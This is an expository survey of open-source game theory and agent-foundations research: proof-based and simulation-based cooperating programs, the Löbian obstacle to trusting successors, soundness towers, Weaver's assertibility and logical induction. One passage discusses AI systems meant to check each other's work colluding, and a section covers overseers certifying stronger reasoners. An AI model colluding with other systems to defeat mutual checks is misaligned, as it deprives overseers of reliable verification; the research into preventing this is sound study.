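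> Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*. Suppose the system proves that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then there is a threshold such that the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above it.

The limit *f*(*k*) must grow fast enough to leave room for the steps of Löb's argument. One step turns a proof into a longer proof that the first proof exists. Another applies a general theorem to a particular *k*, which takes about log *k* digits to write. Critch expects that, in practical proof systems, verifying a proof takes a number of symbols roughly proportional to its length. If so, *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than log *k*.

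FairBot*ₖ* easily meets this requirement, since its proof limit is *k* symbols. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "FairBot*ₖ* cooperates with FairBot*ₖ*". If *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, FairBot*ₖ* finds it and cooperates, which makes *p*(*k*) true. So two copies of FairBot*ₖ* cooperate for all large enough *k*.

Critch then considered programs with different code and different limits. Let *G* be an increasing function. A program A*ₖ* is *G*-fair if the system proves that A*ₖ* cooperates whenever a proof of at most *k* + *G*(*ℓ*) symbols shows that its opponent cooperates with it, where *ℓ* is the length of the opponent's code. The program may also cooperate in other cases.

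The extra allowance *G*(*ℓ*) is needed because a program's code contains its own proof limit. Suppose A's basic limit is a million symbols, while B's limit is a number with ten million digits. A couldn't write down B's code within a million symbols, let alone prove anything about it. The allowance gives A more room when it faces a longer program.

If *G* grows fast enough, then for any two *G*-fair programs A and B there is a threshold *r* such that A*ₘ* and B*ₙ* cooperate whenever their proof limits *m* and *n* are both above *r*, even if one limit is a trillion times the other. The proofs they need are short compared with either limit, so the program with the larger limit gains no advantage from it.

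### Below the threshold

Critch's proof shows that *r* exists but doesn't give its value, which depends on the two programs and the proof system. It also doesn't settle what happens when one limit is above *r* and the other is below it.

A FairBot cooperates only if it proves that the other program cooperates, so two FairBots always make the same move. If the smaller proof budget is too small for any such proof, the FairBot with that budget defects. The other FairBot then can't prove that the first cooperates, however long it searches, so it also defects and gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

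Too small a proof budget makes FairBot miss some chances to cooperate, but it lets other programs exploit CUPOD, which cooperates by default. Critch and colleagues work out the example of CUPOD against DefectBot. With a limit of 10 symbols, CUPOD has no room for a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion symbols, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

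The limit on proof length also understates the computation required. The programs in the paper try every string in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If two FairBots try the known proof of their cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But a proof prepared in advance fits only certain programs, so a program that relies on one gains speed but can handle fewer kinds of opponents. Critch and colleagues leave open the problem of building FairBots that find their own proofs on an ordinary computer.

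FairBot cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. It may defect against an opponent that is certain to cooperate if the opponent's code is too tangled for FairBot to find a proof in time. Critch and colleagues consider this a useful incentive to write programs that others can understand. The incentive applies to strong programs as well as weak ones, because a more sophisticated opponent must still be simple enough, at least in this respect, for its partner to analyze.

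Their list of ten open problems includes calculating the proof lengths that particular outcomes require and determining whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. They couldn't prove what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD. They conjectured that FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but the obvious argument from symmetry had a gap.

### Simulating the opponent

A program can instead simulate its opponent to see what the opponent does, but two programs that simulate each other without a limit never finish. Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019 and describes it in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against this same FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

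When two of these programs meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has probability ε of cooperating without simulating, which ends the chain, and every earlier run then copies that move. With ε = 0.1, a chain has ten runs on average.

The immediate cooperation makes the program slightly exploitable. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. It would get 2 by cooperating, so defecting is no better as long as ε is at most 1/2.

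Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation to proofs because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas running the network only requires a copy of it. But a program that simulates its opponent needs enough computation to run the opponent to completion. Against a FairBot*ₖ* that tries every string in order, this could mean going through at least 2^*k* strings, even when a short proof would give the answer.

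Simulation is also harder with three or more players. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, so the simulations may multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation each may use. A program passes on only a later part of the sequence, so the programs it simulates have fewer levels left.

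With this shared randomness, simulation can support all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem except those in which some player gets no more than the minimum the others could impose. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot support some of Tennenholtz's outcomes.

### Which programs cooperate with which

Oesterheld asked whether programs that predict each other by different methods would still cooperate. He compared the proof-based FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. Critch and colleagues had introduced CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's.

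When the two kinds of FairBot play each other, both cooperate, again because of Löb's theorem. The ε-grounded version cooperates whenever the proof-based version does, because it either cooperates immediately or copies the other's move. The proof-based version cooperates if PA proves that the ε-grounded version does. So if PA proves that the ε-grounded version cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the ε-grounded version cooperates, and the proof-based version cooperates too.

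The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε even against DefectBot, so Oesterheld modifies PrudentBot slightly to require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least *θ*. PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate with each other if *θ* is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, PrudentBot cooperates if *θ* is 0.9 but defects if *θ* is 0.95.

Under this condition, all four programs cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld's note mostly ignores limits on proof length, so it doesn't establish how large a budget each combination needs to cooperate.

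### Machine-checked results from 2026

The theorems about bounded programs depended on assumptions about an unspecified proof system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) fixed a particular system based on PA and proved its results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes FairBot's cooperation as a proof of concept for programs that are more transparent to one another than people can be.

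One earlier assumption was that a system can verify its own proofs with effort proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the bounded Löb argument requires verifying only proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

They also settled the game between FairBot and CUPOD when both have the same limit *k*. CUPOD's code is FairBot's code with C and D exchanged. The new proof system's axioms treat C and D symmetrically, so exchanging them turns any proof into a valid proof of the same length. FairBot therefore finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates exactly when CUPOD finds a proof that FairBot defects. If both searches succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, so both would have proved false statements. Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move. FairBot defects and gets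 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0, as Critch and colleagues had conjectured. The argument doesn't cover programs with different limits, because the symmetry requires equal ones.

Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example in the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues had defined a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and had said that the program and CooperateBot would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that, for large *k*, the program defects against every opponent. If the program defects, the statement it tries to prove is true, because the "if" part is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore lead to a proof of the statement, which would make the program defect. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that the program does defect.

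A bounded PrudentBot is easy to define, but whether it cooperates with FairBot is still unknown. To cooperate, it needs a proof of at most *k* symbols that FairBot*ₖ* defects against DefectBot. FairBot*ₖ* does defect, because its own search, also limited to *k* symbols, fails. But proving that a search has failed can take more symbols than the search allowed. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. A sound system can't contain such a proof, so the program defects, and proving that it does takes more than *k* symbols.

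The bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself if the proof system can show, in a proof of at most *k* symbols, that it has no contradiction of about *k* symbols. Otherwise it defects against both. The lower bounds from Friedman and Pudlák don't settle whether such a short proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues examined 78 pairings of twelve other programs. They determined the outcome of 69, and the other 9 depend on similar questions.

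The programs all search for proofs in the same system, so a bounded PrudentBot can't use stronger axioms as the original did. If its search about DefectBot could also assume that the shared system is consistent, a short proof would be enough, and the bounded Löb theorem would give mutual cooperation with FairBot*ₖ* for large *k*.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that can't read each other's full code. Each program receives probabilities for which of eight programs it faces, and it cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α. The researchers varied how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removed, from none (0) to all (1). With α = 0.8 and information based on the programs' behavior, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and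 every population reached it in simulations where more successful programs became more common. With α = 1, cooperation required complete information.

The researchers wanted to prevent cooperation in some settings, since AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could collude. They prove that information about the opponent is useless if players can change their programs' moves without changing what the other side observes. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

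## 2013–2021: trusting a reasoner as strong as oneself or stronger

FairBot needs a proof about a single move of its opponent. Someone who builds or oversees a reasoner has a harder task, because they must decide whether to let it run without knowing what it will do. IBM's programmers were in this position in the 1990s with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. According to *Vingean reflection*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, they didn't know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to believe that its moves would help it win.

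Deep Blue's programmers could in principle have worked out each of its moves with pencil and paper, since even weak axioms are enough to prove what a halting program outputs. But the calculation would have taken them far too long. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, and a person examining one position a second would have needed more than six years to reproduce one second of its search at that speed.

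Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* summarizes their 2015 argument. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. The usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, doesn't account for this, so Fallenstein and Soares review work on agents that rely on formal proofs. They think real AI systems are unlikely to act only on proofs, but consider proofs the best available model of abstract reasoning.

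In such a model, the parent may reason about "whatever action the successor takes" but not about a particular action it expects. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same restriction to what the successor will observe and to its internal states.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the standard model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A program, the parent, considers building another program, the successor, to act on its behalf. An agent's properties "tile", in the phrase that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, also use, if the agent maintains them over time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to know whether the practice of acting only on proofs can tile:

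1. The parent has a goal G and takes an action only if its formal system T proves that the action leads to G.
2. The successor follows the same rule with a system U. It takes an action *b* only if U proves "if the successor does *b*, then G".
3. The parent can read the successor's code, so T proves that the successor follows this rule.
4. Before it builds the successor, the parent has to prove that G will follow whatever the successor does. It doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs a general argument.
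5. Suppose the successor does *b*. By line 3, U proves "if the successor does *b*, then G". The parent still has to show that this statement is true.
6. The parent therefore needs T to prove, for every *b*, that if U proves "if the successor does *b*, then G", then the statement is true. This is a soundness statement about U.

Löb's theorem blocks line 6 when U is the same system as T. T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ" only when it already proves φ. T would therefore have to prove, for each action, that the action leads to G, and a parent that could do this wouldn't care which action its successor chose.

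Giving the successor stronger axioms doesn't help. If the successor's theory U proves everything that the original agent's theory T proves, and T can verify this, then a proof in T that U is sound would also show that T is sound.

The obstacle also applies to the parent's own future, since a program that keeps running is its own successor. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* raises the question of why an agent that can't formally trust its own reasoning should even believe its continued existence is valuable.

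A fixed limit on the length of the successor's proofs removes the obstacle. For any particular *k*, PA can prove that "if φ has a PA proof of at most *k* symbols, then φ" by checking every string of up to *k* symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, PA proves φ, and otherwise PA proves that there is no such proof. But the check takes longer as *k* grows, so a parent that relies on it needs more computation than its successor. This is a drawback because successors are often built to have more computation than their parents.

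### Down the soundness tower

A parent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. To do so, it needs a statement that covers all possible actions at once, so the reflection principles in the soundness tower must apply to statements about an arbitrary number: "for every *n*, if T proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*)". With principles of this form, a parent that reasons in PA[1] can approve a successor that reasons in PA. A parent at level α can approve successors at any level below α, but none at α or above.

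The level therefore falls with each generation. A parent in PA[5] can have at most five generations of successors, and a program at level 0 can't approve any. A chain that starts at an infinite level also ends. A parent at level ω has to choose a finite level for its first successor, and if it chooses a billion, at most a billion more generations can follow. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every chain of successors on the tower is finite too.

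The same fact about ordinals explains why every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. In the sequence that starts from 4, the first term is 2², the second is 2×3² + 2×3 + 2, and the third is 2×4² + 2×4 + 1. Replacing the bases 2, 3 and 4 with ω gives ω^ω, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. These ordinals decrease even though the terms grow from 4 to 26 to 41. Since ordinals can't decrease forever, the sequence must eventually reach 0.

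Goodstein sequences also show what a successor loses. Let φ(*n*) be the statement "the Goodstein sequence starting from *n* reaches 0". PA can prove that each φ(*n*) has a PA proof, because there is a general recipe for constructing one. The reflection principle in PA[1] then gives φ(*n*) for every *n*, which is Goodstein's theorem. A parent that reasons in PA[1] can therefore prove the theorem, but its successor, which reasons in PA, can't. Suppose both may install a program only if they can prove that it always halts. The parent can install a program that calculates the Goodstein sequence of any number a user enters. The successor must reject this program, although it could approve a version that handles only one fixed number, whichever number that is.

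Each further step down loses something similar. Consider a program that does the following for an input *n*:

1. It goes through all PA[*k*] proofs of at most *n* symbols and lists the programs that they prove to halt on every input.
2. It runs each of these programs on *n*.
3. It adds up their outputs and returns the total plus 1.

PA[*k*+1] has the axiom that PA[*k*]'s theorems are true, so it proves that this program always halts. PA[*k*] can't prove this, because if it could, the program would be on its own list for large enough *n*, and its output would have to be larger than itself.

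### An endless chain of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for chains that never end. One of their constructions uses a trick that the logician Albert Visser had used as well. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, present Visser's version, which defines theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. ZF is the set theory ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. The theory T*ₙ* depends on whether any number from 0 to *n* codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF:

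- If none does, T*ₙ* is a weak theory of arithmetic plus reflection principles for T*ₙ*₊₁.
- If one does, T*ₙ* is only the weak theory.

If ZF is consistent, the first case always applies. Each theory then proves the next one's theorems to be true, and the chain never runs out. One might expect such a circle of approval to produce a contradiction, but it doesn't:

1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let *n* be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. T*ₙ* is then the weak theory, and T₀ is that theory with *n* reflection steps added. ZF proves that any such theory is consistent.
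2. ZF can carry out this argument, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is equivalent to "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".
3. If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction. By line 2 it would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.
4. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent. If this were false, T₀ could also prove that it was false, so T₁ is consistent. The same argument applies to each later theory.

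The theories are consistent but unsound. Each of them proves that ZF is inconsistent, and hence that the chain stops somewhere.

This can ruin an agent's plans. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button, and agent *n*, which reasons in T*ₙ*, can press it or hand the task to agent *n*+1. Agent *n*+1 will act, because it can always prove that pressing the button works. Whatever it does, it will have a proof in T*ₙ*₊₁ that its action leads to someone pressing the button. T*ₙ* proves that such proofs can be trusted, so agent *n* may hand over the task. If every later agent does the same, nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox. It can't happen on the soundness tower, because the agent at level 0 can't approve a successor and has to press the button itself.

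Other endless chains have a similar weakness. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) proves a general limit, which concerns statements of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*, some checkable condition holds." No program can list an endless sequence of theories that each prove only true statements of this form and prove that the next theory does too. The limit applies to programs that build one another, since running the first produces a list of the rest.

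Weaker kinds of assurance can continue forever. There are endless sequences of theories in which each theory proves that the next proves only true statements of the form "for every *x* there is a *y*", such as "this program halts on every input", and all the theories do prove only true statements of this form. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had already shown that there is an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh show that PA can't prove, for any such consistency sequence, that every theory in it proves the next one consistent, so a designer who reasons in PA can't certify the whole chain in advance. The known examples also depend on self-reference or other special tricks. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* observes that the theories mathematicians actually use seem to allow no endless descent in consistency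 strength.

### Acting on provability

One can also change the rule for acting on the theories rather than the theories themselves. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines an agent that may act once it has verified some statement A. An assistant with the same axioms reports that it has proved A. The agent can conclude only that A is provable, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The agent has the same problem with its own reasoning when it can easily prove that a proof of A exists but the proof is too long to write out.

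Weaver shows that an obvious solution, letting the agent act on "A is provable" whenever it may act on A, leaves two gaps. The agent might prove that φ(*n*) is provable for every *n* without being able to prove that φ(*n*) holds for every *n*. This happens in PA when φ(*n*) is the statement that the Goodstein sequence starting at *n* terminates. Or the agent might prove "A is true or A is provable" without proving either part. The agent also can't ignore the word "provable". PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this would become the statement that if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1.

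Weaver therefore adds a new term, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect justification. The axioms let the agent infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The agent can then prove that every theorem of its own system is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent never concludes that these theorems are true. A separate rule lets it act on "A is assertible" wherever it could act on A, which closes both gaps.

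The rule is safe only if the original axioms are sound. If they are, the new system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. But an agent that starts with PA and the axiom that PA is inconsistent can prove that 0 = 1 is assertible, even though its system is consistent.

Weaver's rule works for an assistant that only proves theorems. A successor that acts is harder to approve, because the parent must approve all its future judgments in advance. Weaver therefore introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each exactly 1 larger than the next. The parent may act if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on for κ₁ levels, that the goal is met. The successor needs only κ₂ levels, and the extra level lets the parent approve it.

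All these agents can share the same axioms, and the chain never ends. But ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so they can't serve as the constants. The rule also allows the agents to hand a task along forever. Weaver thought that the problem of delegated action, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had posed it, probably had no standard solution.

### Other ways around Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for the usual logics of knowledge in philosophy and game theory, which assume that whatever an agent knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) considers agents that can understand self-referential sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 2". If such an agent also knows that it knows whatever it knows, Löb's theorem applies, and the agent "knows" every statement, true or false.

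Ahrenbach's solution is to weaken the axioms. The obvious one to weaken is the assumption that an agent who knows something also knows that they know it, which corresponds to P3 in the proof of Löb's theorem. Weakening it may be reasonable for people, but it doesn't help an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of PA, because P3 is then a fact about arithmetic that no designer can remove.

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) took a more practical approach with HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. They implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" by assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists. From this assumption, HOL4 can construct a model of its own logic, in which everything the logic proves is true. They also had to ensure that φ means the same inside and outside the model.

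The added assumption again gives the trusting system stronger axioms than the system it trusts. Fallenstein and Kumar extend the method with an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Fallenstein wanted to find engineering problems that theory alone might miss. The most important problem found came from how HOL handles statements that apply to many types of object at once.

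Agents that hold probabilities instead of proofs may avoid the obstacle altogether, as Demski and colleagues note.

### An overseer with weaker axioms

An overseer who reasons in PA can't certify a system that reasons in PA[1]. If PA could prove that all of PA[1]'s theorems are true, PA could also prove that its own theorems are true. Studying the system's code for longer doesn't help, because the overseer already knows exactly how the system reasons. He lacks an axiom stating that what the system proves is true.

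He may still be able to confirm individual conclusions by running a program whose output the system has predicted, or by checking a proof that uses only axioms he accepts.

For some conclusions he needs to assume only that the system is consistent. Suppose it proves that a controller will never open two valves at the same time. If the controller did open both at some step, the system could prove that too, by calculating the controller's behavior up to that step, and would then contradict itself. So a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic is right whenever it proves that a program will never do some checkable thing.

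A reasoner's consistency isn't enough to justify trusting its conclusion that something will eventually happen. For example, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a system that is consistent but unsound. This system proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed, and an overseer who trusted that conclusion would wait forever for the search to finish.

### Does trust require a proof?

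In an online exchange in 2021, a critic of the Löbian obstacle argued that artificial agents could rely on their own reasoning without proving it sound, as people do every day. A logic's symbols have no meaning until someone connects them with the world, so the truth of its conclusions depends partly on something outside the logic. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason perfectly and still be wrong about the game. According to the critic, any agent that acts on its conclusions already believes, without stating it, that its logic fits its surroundings, and this belief applies equally to proofs from other agents. The critic also thought that a definition of trust must be wrong if it implies that agents don't trust themselves.

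A defender of the problem replied that the critic had to explain how the agent uses the unstated belief. If the belief never affects what the agent does, the agent is the same as the one in the 2013 model and still can't approve its successor. If it does affect decisions, one can write it as an axiom that the logic L is sound. The agent then reasons in a stronger logic, L′, and can trust others who reason in L. But its future self also reasons in L′, so the agent has the same problem with L′ that it had with L.

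The critic answered that both agents could hold the extra belief but accept only proofs in L from each other. The critic considered it a separate problem whether the other agent would then act on those proofs as promised. The defender objected that this left out the decision to delegate, which was the point of the model. The defender later admitted insisting too rigidly on one definition of trust, and said the claim in the 2013 paper was only that Löb's theorem seems at first to present an obstacle.

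In terms of Weaver's distinction between assistants and successors, the critic's proposal is enough for an assistant that supplies proofs, because the agent can adopt a rule of acting on them. But it doesn't let an agent that acts only on proofs approve a successor that does the same. The critic is right that an agent could have a rule allowing it to build such successors, but the designer would then be making the decision to trust them, and the agent's own reasoning wouldn't support it.

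### The objection from program verification

A researcher who worked on program verification raised a more practical objection in another online discussion. No method can decide every question about what programs do, yet engineers regularly prove useful facts about particular programs. An AI system that modifies itself can choose changes that are easy to verify. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every transition that might occur between them, so that it would only have to check a finite automaton. It could also demand a proof of safety with every change.

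A researcher working on the Löbian obstacle replied that the problem had nothing to do with undecidability. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff started from a design that demands a proof with every modification, and the difficulty appears when such a system tries to approve another of the same design. Ordinary verification follows the details of a program, such as a counter that decreases until a loop ends. The first system in a long series can't follow the details of the millionth, which a much smarter system will have built on principles that the first doesn't understand. It has to show instead that each system in the series accepts only safe successors, and this requires the soundness statement that Löb's theorem prevents it from proving.

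The verification researcher still doubted that the problem would matter in practice. He said that human reasoning doesn't seem to run into it, and he knew of no concrete example from AI or verification work where the problem arose. His opponent agreed about ordinary human reasoning but didn't think such reasoning was reliable enough for a system that has to get a billion modifications right.

Many modifications don't raise the problem. If a program replaces a slow sorting method with a faster one, it can prove that both always give the same result, so the change does no harm whether or not the program's general reasoning is sound. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying systems are worth reconsidering now that verification and language models have improved, provided each modification carries a proof. A fixed proof checker can examine these proofs one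 at a time. The Löbian obstacle returns if a modification replaces the checker with one that accepts proofs the old checker will never see.

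## 2016–2025: reasoners that hold probabilities instead of proofs

A parent that acts only on proofs must be certain that its successor's conclusions are true, and Löb's theorem rules that out. A reasoner that holds probabilities could settle for being 95% sure. But ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A reasoner who obeys the rule must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated it.

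In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners that haven't had time to work out everything that follows from their axioms, and gave an algorithm that meets it.

### Beliefs as market prices

The standard treats probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a reasoner who gives it a probability of 75% must buy and sell shares at 75 cents. Trading takes place in days:

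1. A slow process publishes theorems. On day *n* it might publish every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most *n* characters.
2. The reasoner sets a price for each statement.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader is a program whose computing time on day *n* is at most polynomial in *n*.

A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A loss or gain counts as possible if simple logic and the theorems published so far don't rule it out. A reasoner that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

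For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and every later purchase is guaranteed to earn 50 cents. A logical inductor therefore has to raise the price toward $1.

The algorithm combines more and more traders into one, giving each a fixed budget and a small weight. On day *n* it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, so its total gain stays below $1. No single trader can gain without limit, because the combined trader contains a scaled-down copy of it and would then gain without limit too.

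Such prices exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Take the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at any other price would win every time. But if the order has to change gradually from buying to selling, the trader does neither at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose that price.

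### Programs that run too long to check

Suppose a program can quickly write out a list of provable statements. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the probability a logical inductor gives to the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are.

For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input *n*, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write, and running the program would prove it, but the run might not finish until long after day *n*. The inductor still learns to give such statements a high probability by day *n*. If the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 5 cents and repeat, never risking more than $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician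 G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

If an efficient trader can find no pattern to use, the inductor learns the right frequency. For example, it assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a very late digit of π is a 7, assuming such digits are hard to predict.

An inductor can also face something like Scriven's avoider. Suppose a program turns right on day *n* exactly when the inductor's probability that it will turn right is below 50%. The inductor's probability then approaches 50% and ends up so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The inductor can't predict the program, but traders can't profit by betting on it either. An observer with enough computation to calculate the inductor's exact probability can work out which way the program turned.

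An inductor can learn about reasoners with stronger axioms. If its published theorems come from PA and ZFC is consistent, it becomes confident that ZFC has no contradiction of up to *f*(*n*) symbols, for any computable function *f*. An algorithm that trusted every theory until someone refuted it would do this too, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories before anyone finds the contradictions, provided that a program can quickly list the theories. PA can neither prove nor disprove that PA has no contradiction of any length, so the inductor's probability for that statement settles strictly between 0 and 1.

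### No deadline for being right

All these guarantees hold only in the limit, so an inductor can be wrong about the first billion statements on a list and still meet the standard.

There is also no program that can calculate how long the errors will last. Suppose a program could calculate, for each statement and each margin, a day after which the inductor's probability would be within that margin of 1 if the statement were provable. It could then test whether a statement is provable by searching for a proof while also searching for a margin that the probability still misses after the calculated day. One of these searches would always succeed, because the probability of an unprovable statement settles below 1. This would be a general test for provability, and no such test exists.

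The standard also protects the inductor only against traders that run in polynomial time. A trader with more time, enough to calculate late digits of π, could buy shares at 10 cents whenever the digit was a 7 and earn 90 cents on about one day in ten forever. The inductor itself needs far more computation than any of the traders it is safe from, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal".

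### Choosing a policy early

An agent that bases its decisions on a logical inductor can still lose to a weaker predictor in Drescher's problem. If it thinks long enough to learn the forecast, it takes both boxes, and the predictor can foresee this. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a remedy, which develops Nesov's idea of deciding with only a small part of the available computation:

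1. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time.
2. It uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, a rule that says what to do for each thing it might work out later.
3. It thinks for longer and follows the policy.

At step 2, the agent doesn't yet know the forecast, so it can still treat the forecast as depending on its policy. If it expects the forecast to match the policy, it chooses one box and keeps to that choice even after calculating what the opaque box holds. The predictor can follow the short calculation in steps 1 and 2, so it fills the box.

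The drawback is that the agent chooses its policy when its beliefs are least reliable. Suppose someone offers it an even bet of $1 that a certain digit of π is odd, and calculating the digit costs 2 cents. The agent's early probabilities can be almost anything, so it might start out 99% sure that the digit is odd. Betting without calculating then seems to be worth 98 cents, while calculating first and betting only if the digit is odd seems to be worth 99 cents minus the 2-cent cost, or 97 cents. So the agent bets without calculating, and if the digit is even, it loses a dollar that it could have saved by spending 2 cents.

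The agent can always choose a policy of thinking longer before deciding, but it will do so only if its early beliefs reflect how unreliable they are. Logical induction doesn't guarantee this at early times. Demski left open whether there is a principled way to wait until the prices make sense without learning too much. He called policy selection "just a dirty trick" that gave no insight into the underlying problem.

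Demski and colleagues later used a thought experiment to describe what a better method would do. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses.

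Whether the agent should use the practice tosses depends on how the predictor decides about the $100. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the actual tosses, the agent should estimate the coin's bias from them and agree to pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible set of practice tosses, the agent should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to. They don't yet know how to build such an agent, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when the agent learns something only by thinking.

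### Two agents that both choose early

Demski later came to think that choosing early also fails when several agents do it. An agent that fixes its policy first has the advantage over an opponent that adapts, like a player who always goes straight in chicken. But if both players fix their policies early, both may commit to going straight, in which case each gets a payoff of 0.

Each agent wants to decide before the other, but also wants to know how the other would respond to each policy it might choose. Choosing a policy is harder than choosing one action, and deciding sooner leaves less time to do it. Demski described the result as a race to make the most uninformed decision.

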